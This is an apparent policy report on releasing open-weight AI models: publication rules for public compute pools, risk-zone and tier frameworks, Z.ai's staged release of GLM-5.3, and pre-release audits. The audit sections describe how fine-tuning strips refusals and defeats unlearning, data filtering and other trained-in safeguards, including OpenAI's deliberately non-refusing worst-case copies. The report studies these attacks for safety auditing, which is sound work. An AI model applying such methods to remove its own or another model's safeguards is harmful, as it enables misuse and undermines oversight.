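| Laboratory modelled on CERN | Member states, by national income | Council of member states | Visiting scientists, by application | Unsettled; CERN's own rule favours publication |
| Public AI Inference Utility | Donated compute | Its maintainers and partner institutions | The public | Control over the hosted service only |
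| India summit charter | No binding contributions | None with power over members | Left to each country | Left to each country |

Of the four proposals, only GovAI's addresses misuse in detail, and it is also the least ambitious. The CERN model has the most developed plans for funding and governance, but its publication rule would need rewriting before anyone applied it to model weights.

### Should publicly funded models be open?

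Some public compute pools already make publication a condition of access. Nagar and Eaves report that EuroHPC has let companies use its machines if they commit to publishing the results. But a company can publish a paper about a model without releasing its weights, so some advocates of public AI would also require the model itself to be open.

One argument for publishing publicly funded models is fairness, because taxpayers should not have to pay for them twice. Publication also makes it harder for one company to capture the benefit of a public grant, and it saves others from repeating the work. For example, training the larger Apertus model again at 40% efficiency would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or roughly a month on all of Isambard-AI.

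Singapore's experience shows that others can save effort by building on open models. Its team trained the first SEA-LION model, for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch, partly because the licence of Meta's first Llama model did not allow commercial use. Once open models with more permissive licences appeared, the team built on those instead and spent its effort on the languages those models covered badly.

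Governments also have reasons other than safety to keep a model closed. Lu and colleagues point out that the state could charge companies for access, and that publishing the training data gives away a national advantage. But they also note that the government has to maintain and improve a closed model without outside help. None of this justifies secrecy on safety grounds, and a government that wants revenue should say so.

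Danger is a better reason to exempt a model from a publication rule. If a model trained on a public machine could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the rule would force the state to distribute it permanently. So far this problem is hypothetical for public models. Apertus adds almost nothing to what an attacker could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an exception for dangerous models would not have stopped Apertus from being released. Now is a good time to write the exception, before anyone has a valuable model to protect and a reason to argue about the wording.

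The compute used to train a model could determine whether it needs a review. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered the larger Apertus model but not BLOOM. The result of the review should depend on tests that compare the model with those already open and with a fixed earlier baseline, and someone other than the developer or the funder should run them. If the model passes, the developer publishes it. If it fails, the pool keeps the weights and offers access through an interface, as GovAI proposed, so the public still gets some use from what it paid for.

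Officials might use such an exception to withhold any model they would rather not share. The reviewer should therefore publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and reconsider the decision about every six months. These repeated reviews would also answer the objection that withholding a model is pointless once a foreign company releases a similar one, because the next review could take that release into account.

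Withholding weights only helps if nobody steals them. University supercomputers serve many users and exchange large files with the outside world every day, which makes it hard to keep a dangerous model secure on them. A funder that wants to train models near the danger threshold would have to pay for much stronger security before training starts. If it can't afford that, it should probably not train them.

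Requiring every grant recipient to publish model weights would also do harm. A firm that fine-tunes a model on medical notes could expose patients by publishing the weights, and a security researcher may need a model that attacks networks well to test a defence. Small projects like these should be allowed to keep their models private. A publication requirement makes most sense for general models trained from scratch with large public grants, where the public has paid for most of the work and many others could use the result.

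## Deciding whether and in what stages to publish weights

A public funder can attach a safety review to its grants, but most open-weight models come from companies that decide for themselves what to release. The framework by Tse and colleagues, published by Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, sets out a procedure for that decision. It applies only to models whose dangerous abilities are close to the strongest available, so it does not cover most open releases. Because Z.ai publishes weights itself, it knows the practical problems but also has an interest in rules that it can meet.

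### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a coding model that is good at finding software flaws. Under the framework, the developer would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm using four dimensions.

One factor in deciding whether to publish weights is the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and who will oversee it. While the model runs on the developer's own service, the developer knows these conditions and can change them. Once the weights are public, the model may run in a hospital, on a student's computer or on a criminal's server, and the developer has to assume that nobody is overseeing it.

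The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of people:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for getting past a model's refusals;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single server;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build tools around it;
- well-resourced actors, with skills, data and chips comparable to the developer's own.

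Once a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, the developer should measure how capable a well-resourced actor could make the model by training it further. The developer of the coding model would therefore try to train it to be better at attacks before testing it.

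Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover. For the coding model, this depends largely on how quickly people install security updates. Publishing the weights can also improve resilience by giving defenders the model, provided they adapt faster than attackers.

The framework uses one overall judgement, with no separate pass mark for each dimension. The first three dimensions determine how much risk the release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model could therefore be acceptable in a country that updates its software quickly but not in one that doesn't. Published weights go to both countries at once, so a cautious developer would judge resilience by the less prepared places where the model could do serious damage.

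The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted people or an interface |
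| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in a field such as hacking or biology | Suspend the release and reassess |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting platforms and defenders have to limit the damage.

The framework takes its red lines from a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. It gives no formula for combining the four dimensions, and it allows for different people reaching different conclusions about the same model. That flexibility is reasonable while the science is at an early stage, but it also lets a developer that wants to publish a model find a way to justify placing it in the green zone.

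### Why thresholds are lower for open weights

A company that hosts a model can keep a yellow-zone risk tolerable by checking customers, filtering requests and closing accounts. It loses all three controls when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people try to use a model for an attack, and the model raises each person's chance of success by two percentage points. If the host's safeguards stop 95% of them, the model causes about one extra successful attack. If the weights are public and the safeguards stop nobody, it causes about 20. Public release would cause about one extra attack only if the model raised each person's chance by 0.1 percentage points instead of two.

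The size of the gap depends on how well the host's safeguards work. If they stopped only half of attempts, publication would double the number of successful attacks instead of multiplying it by 20. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed models have been misused too, and that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning the model through an interface. Anyone arguing for a much lower threshold for open weights therefore needs evidence that the safeguards on closed models stop most attackers.

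### Who assigns the tiers, and who may download

Two other schemes would give outsiders more say in the decision. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that government safety institutes set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would then apply them. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument linking a specific safety claim to its evidence.

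Most models would stay open under this scheme. If a model exceeded the threshold but was scientifically valuable, only credentialed researchers could download it, as with some biomedical databases. Others could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Supporters of common thresholds point out that one company can withhold a model while another publishes a similar one. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, with few constraints. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but the two companies followed different standards.

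Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. An assessor gives a system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest result decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Under Toh and Jain's proposal, anyone could download tier 1 models, even anonymously. Tier 2 models could be open or restricted, depending on their ability, and tier 3 weights would not be public. A developer couldn't move a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. An independent body would certify the tiers, and an international standards organisation would publish the criteria.

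Autonomy is the hardest of the four to judge from weights, because it depends partly on the software they run with. A person who downloads a tier 2 model can connect it to tools and let it work unsupervised for hours, which might put the system in tier 3. The assessor would have to score the autonomy users could add as well as what the developer supplies.

| | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues | Toh and Jain |
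|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer | Safety institutes set thresholds and developers apply them | Preferably an independent body |
| Main evidence | Ability after deliberate tampering, weighed against resilience | A safety case and tests against specific threats | Tests for dangerous abilities, plus autonomy, field and declared use |
| Who may download a model near the frontier? | Possibly everyone, after a staged release | Credentialed researchers, if it exceeds the threshold | Not the public; vetted organisations get structured access |

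Independent assignment is better in principle, since a developer that has paid for a model wants people to use it. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a safety institute in London can't make a company in Beijing follow its thresholds. Although the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is the least independent of the three schemes, it is probably the most likely to influence the next major open release.

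### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried a staged release three months before the framework came out. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that its results at building exploits were more than double its predecessor's.

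All of this improvement came from further training of the model behind GLM-5.2. A rule that required review only for models trained from scratch would not have covered it.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, but reports differ on who else could use it. Axios described access as limited to the partners, whereas *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed paid subscriptions and an API as available while the weights were still due. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* suggests that Z.ai reserved only the sensitive exploit features for partners, which could explain the difference.

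According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy, and users can remove it.

The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the IT company noze. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before commercial use if its group has revenue above $10 billion in any 12-month period. This condition affects the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams, but not small hosts or individuals.

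By 2 September, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the main GLM-5.3 model. Its model card later showed 410,074 in a month and listed 37 compressed versions, which need less hardware to run. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash had about 441,000 downloads by 2 September. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Flash's weights were already out under the ordinary MIT licence while the main model's were still due. The delay therefore didn't cover the version with more downloads by that date, although Flash may be less capable at hacking.

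### What the delay could and could not do

The delay gave Z.ai and its partners 11 days to test the model before the decision became permanent. It also gave defenders some time to prepare. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other maintainers' code. But earlier models may have found some of these flaws regardless of the delay, and the list doesn't show how many users had installed fixes by 25 August.

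Z.ai may also have set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so a more independent assessment would be useful.

The eleven-day delay was short compared with the lag between closed and open models in hacking, which AISI put at four to seven months, so it lengthened defenders' preparation time by only 5 to 9%. It also couldn't solve recurring problems. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, and every new fix creates another interval in which an attacker can do the same.

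It is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. Under the framework, a model belongs in the green zone only if even versions without safeguards pose an acceptable risk. Z.ai's model card reports the model's abilities but not the security partners' findings. Like the Apertus team, Z.ai announced a release date before the final checks were complete. A more convincing staged release would tie each stage to a result. For example, Z.ai could have promised to wait until maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws its partners found.

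OpenAI and Anthropic handle this risk differently. They permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the July tests of Kimi K3, in which the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, as a sign that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests. Those results offer little reassurance about GLM-5.3, because it scored well above Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

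### Downloads for approved users only

Developers who want a longer-lasting restriction can let approved users download the weights and refuse everyone else. One leaked copy defeats this restriction. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients, 63% with 100 and more than 99% with 500. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later.

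The restriction can still reduce harm after a leak. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, and claim only that their tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. A full-precision copy of GLM-5.3 is about 1.5 terabytes, so passing it on takes some effort. Large hosting platforms can refuse to carry a leaked model, and reputable companies are unlikely to build on one they have no right to use. As a result, fewer people would make the compressed versions and simple guides that help unskilled users. The restriction would do little to hinder a determined group with its own engineers.

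Traceability may also deter leaks. A developer can hide a different mark in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the recipient it came from. Tse and colleagues note that people can remove such marks with some effort. The threat of being traced most deters universities and companies with a reputation to lose, and does little to deter a thief who breaks into their computers.

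Requiring approval for access to weights excludes independent researchers and small foreign institutions, which are also the groups least likely to get into a public compute pool.

Gated download makes sense for a model whose eventual leak would be tolerable. A model that can hack may fit this description if defenders can use the months before a leak to repair their systems. If a single leak could help someone start an epidemic, the developer should keep the weights and offer access through an interface or a sandbox.

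### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, the American debate turned to whether the government should restrict open weights at all. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the leading US models, and US officials accused the company of building it by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could sanction Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

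Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was published in response on 24 July. More than 200 organisations eventually signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It supports openness partly because open models let a company avoid depending on one supplier and use a cheap model for simple work. It also argues that openness can improve safety, because defenders need models as good as the attackers', outsiders can find faults in a model they can inspect, and reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

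The signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. They didn't say what evidence would make a restriction timely, or whether one could ever be timely before harm had occurred. Many signatories also profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he also wrote that it was hard to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Anthropic instead asked for controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei's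 worries included authoritarian governments overtaking the US in AI, a separate issue from misuse by criminals.

Critics thought these requests would achieve much of what a ban would. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He argued that restrictions would push developers around the world to build on non-American tools, and that distillation is a form of learning, not theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, added that Anthropic had itself made much the same case as the letter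 when Washington pulled its Fable 5 model in June.

Both Anthropic and the signatories opposed a ban, so their disagreement is about mandatory testing. A closed model can pass a test with its filters and monitoring in place, but an open model has to pass without them because users can remove them. The same rule would therefore block more open models than closed ones, which would commercially benefit companies like Anthropic. The difference in risk is real, and Anthropic's interest doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than a competitor to write the tests and publish the pass marks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly concluded that rules should depend on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone.

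### The argument that restriction undermines safety

A stronger objection is that restrictions could make AI less safe. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that people who lose access to open models won't stop using AI. Some will secretly use unapproved tools, some will depend on foreign cloud companies, and others will turn to providers with weaker oversight. Regulators would see less of what people do, and risk would not fall correspondingly.

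The objection matters most for countries with little computing power. Gomes cites research from 2024 that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. An institution elsewhere can download a small open model and adapt it on ordinary machines, but it can't train its own.

Gomes's evidence that people evade restrictions is indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both findings show that people get around bans, but the first concerns chips and the second mostly hosted services. Neither measures what would happen if developers withheld the weights of their most dangerous models and kept publishing the rest.

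Gomes also points out that closed models share the main technical weakness. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain respond persuasively that a provider can detect such an attack on a hosted model and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

Gomes proposes wide release with controls built into the chips that run the weights, rather than unrestricted release. These controls could, for instance, record training runs or limit unapproved ones. Existing chips lack them, and small models run on consumer hardware, so the proposal can't yet replace care in deciding what to publish.

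The most useful part of Gomes's argument is the distinction between restricting weights with a supervised alternative and restricting them without one. Gomes expects more users to stay where someone can audit them if they can get subsidised access to a monitored cloud. A public compute pool with hosted models, like the Swiss service at CSCS, could provide that access, but the larger pools mostly exclude foreign institutions. If governments want developers to withhold a dangerous model, they should pay for hosted access that foreign researchers can use too.

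## Testing a model before its weights are published

Developers often test an open-weight model in the form they plan to release, for example by counting how many harmful requests it refuses, but attackers can modify the model after release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI tested both the release version and a copy it had deliberately trained to simulate the worst case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes one test, which used long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy beat the expert score of about 20%.

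An audit should therefore estimate the most that a capable holder of the weights could get from them. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, write a requirement of this kind as an inequality. In simplified form:

max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over all a in A(B) and all f in F

Here θ stands for the weights, and A(B) for the set of alterations that an attacker with budget B could make. F is the set of ways to question the model, M_f is its score when questioned in way f, and τ is the highest score the auditor will accept. Nobody can try every alteration, so the highest score found in an audit is a lower bound on the true maximum. A high score is good evidence of danger, but a low one may just mean that the testers had too little time, money or skill.

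### The stages of an audit

The auditor starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack and with what money, skill and data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a classification of attackers for this purpose. The threat model should include attackers who start from a version of the weights that others have already improved. A developer that also sells closed models should consider the warning from Bengio and colleagues that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

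The auditor needs full access to the weights and enough chips to train them further. A chat window or ordinary programming interface does not give enough access. The auditor should also test the exact files that the developer will publish. Developers often train in one number format and release in a less precise one, and Proud and Fram found that this conversion can erase small changes to the weights. A safeguard that works during training may therefore be weaker in the released copy.

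The auditor then tries to build the most dangerous version that the attacker in the threat model would have the resources to make. Testing a copy without refusals separately from a copy with extra training in biology or hacking helps show how much of the danger was already in the weights. The auditor should also ask questions in several formats. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, models refused all 159 questions about geography but could usually still recognise the right answer when shown it. The altered copies are hazardous. OpenAI did not release the ones it made, and an auditor should keep such copies on isolated machines and delete them after a fixed period.

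The auditor should next compare the model with the best open models, the best closed ones and a fixed earlier baseline. The comparison is fair only if the auditor puts similar effort into testing each model. Otherwise, the new model may look more dangerous than the others because the auditor worked harder on it.

The developer should then record its decision and the test result that would have stopped the release. It has to set that threshold before seeing the scores, or it can adjust the threshold to fit them. If the developer uses risk zones like those of Tse and colleagues, the record should explain why the altered copies, as well as the release version, belong in the chosen zone.

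Finally, the record should list the changes that would require a new test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist for the documents that accompany a model. The checklist covers whether developers repeated their safety tests after adding synthetic data, after distillation, and after training on people's preferences between answers. It also includes a comparison with the base model. These items suit both original developers and makers of derivative models.

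New attack techniques and new tools are also good reasons to retest, even though the developer can't recall published weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the report on GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits to 29 October 2026, two months after Z.ai published the weights. The finding came too late to affect that release, but browser makers could still use it, and so could Z.ai when making its decision about its next model.

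### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers simulated this attacker using the company's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

The researchers made one copy of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and further copies with extra training in biology or hacking. They trained the biology copy with access to a web browser and gave it laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors to find. They trained the hacking copy on 264 competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology,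 that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher |
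| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing, but barely helped in hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological ability already public but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

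The conclusion was reasonable for that model at that time. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Other limits could have led them to underestimate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues shared the concern that small increments could add up over a series of releases.

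The hacking results are now badly out of date as a guide to open models in general, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has completed simulated network attacks in its standard released version.

### How rare such tests are

OpenAI's example did not quickly become normal practice. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also found no standard procedure for these tests. Results can change with the training settings, the data and the type of alteration, so two developers can both report a "worst-case" test but have run quite different tests.

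The closest large comparison from 2026 is *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It runs each attack on each model with many settings, so a model is less likely to pass by accident. It compares safeguards across models but does not document a decision about whether to release one.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose standards for proportional evaluation and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

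For most open releases, outsiders therefore have little basis for telling a harmless model from one that nobody tested properly. The 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, since a small model may fail every standard and still be of little use to an attacker.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A developer can publish filters for requests and answers alongside its weights, and honest companies may use them, but anyone running the model can switch them off. The developer can monitor use and check customers only on its own service, so the only safeguards in every copy are those trained into the weights, such as refusals or gaps in the model's knowledge.

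A safeguard's value depends on its tamper resistance, which is how well it survives deliberate alteration of the model. Refusals are easy to remove. A copy of a model that OpenAI altered refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make that training expensive.

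A more ambitious approach is unlearning, in which the developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. It doesn't work reliably, but if it did, developers could repair a model after a test found a problem. According to Casper and colleagues, the longest that outside testers had confirmed unlearning could withstand fine-tuning was several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. *TamperBench* also reports that current defences added after the main training largely fail.

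Proud and Fram tried several unlearning methods on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, including facts about films and the ability to program in Perl. They wanted a method that removed the target, withstood attack and left related skills intact, but none did all three. The cleanest removals of Perl skills lost at least half their effect after training on eight examples, while broader removals often damaged other programming skills. They work for Reflection, an American developer of open models that would benefit from a working method, which makes their negative result more convincing. They conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

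### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and were each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, but their training data was filtered differently.

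The filter worked in two stages. A quick search for a list of terms common in papers on biological threats passed about 8 to 9% of documents to the second stage, where a small language model classified each one as being about the unwanted subject or not. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the small model used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had caught.

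The filtered models were tested with harmless questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. When they had to answer without a list of choices, they did no better than chance. Their general ability did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

That is a large relative improvement over a very weak starting point. At the efficiency assumed earlier for public compute pools, processing 300 million tokens with a model of this size would take about nine GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker can easily run extra steps, and suggest that good training data may be the real obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Assembling a dangerous dataset would also take rare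 expertise, but nobody has measured how much.

A model can also use information it never learned. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. Adding another kind of safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defences stopped attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Because many models now search the web, filtering protects best against knowledge that is hard to find online.

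How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how thoroughly the developer does it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Filtering has not reliably prevented toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, neither of which requires precise knowledge. Hacking skills may be even harder to filter out, because attackers and defenders need many of the same ones. Moonshot reportedly cut back the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still good at hacking.

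*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* models' measured advantage in tamper resistance can disappear under a different test set-up. It argues that removing information can't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to recover it. An auditor should therefore run tampering tests on a filtered model rather than rely on the filtering.

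Filtering pretraining data has been the preferred safeguard for models trained on biological sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Results from text models may not carry over to these models.

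### Suppression during training

The most promising result of late 2026 came from combining filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training set's tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

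To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The figures below are the amounts of fine-tuning this took, in millions of tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
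| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the necessary fine-tuning by about 20. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry auditors are far larger. General performance changed little, but the models became somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

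The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. Training a model with a billion weights on 2.09 million tokens needs about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly half a minute on one modern chip at 40% efficiency. The token count is not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different subject and a different measure of recovery. Nobody yet knows whether the trend continues to models hundreds of times larger, or whether suppression would work on hacking without ruining the model for programmers.

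A developer also has to choose filtering or suppression before the main training run. If an audit finds a problem in the finished model, the developer can't add either without repeating most of the work. It therefore makes sense to involve an auditor before training starts, when the data is still easy to change.

### Who should do the audit

Developers know their models best and have the strongest tools for altering them, but they also want to publish them. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of a new safeguard often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outsiders who test the same kinds of safeguard undo them with far less training.

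OpenAI asked outsiders only to review its testing method for gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the study and details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI improved several tests in response but listed three urgent recommendations that it had not carried out.

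METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. The review improved the study. For instance, OpenAI added training data that resembled a test on laboratory errors, where its models had been furthest from expert level.

METR worked under restrictive terms, however. It could propose only work that OpenAI could finish within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It was under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

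The least satisfactory part was OpenAI's response to METR's request for clear criteria for the "High" threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Neither METR nor the public could therefore check whether any plausible score would have stopped the release.

A better arrangement would have the developer do the expensive training, since few outsiders have equivalent tools, while the auditor specifies the attacks and keeps some test questions secret. The auditor should receive the pass marks before the results. It should be free to publish its verdict, and the developer should be able to remove only dangerous details and genuine trade secrets.

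Government institutes are natural candidates to test models before release because they don't depend on developers for income and can handle classified information about threats. But their coverage is uneven. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. These models seem to need the review more, since developers can still fix a closed model if a problem is discovered after release.

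### Who should pay

If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor risks losing its next contract. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a public body assigning an auditor to each model. This would cost developers about the same, but they could no longer pick a lenient auditor. Some public money would still be needed to audit models whose developers are abroad or refuse to contribute.

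The cost of audits would fall very unevenly without some allowance for size. A $2 million audit would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $200 million to build, but would double the cost of a $2 million model. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarises a paper in the journal *Science* that proposes a three-step check on whether a required evaluation justifies its burden, including compute, staff effort and disruption. The evaluation must first provide meaningful information about the risk.

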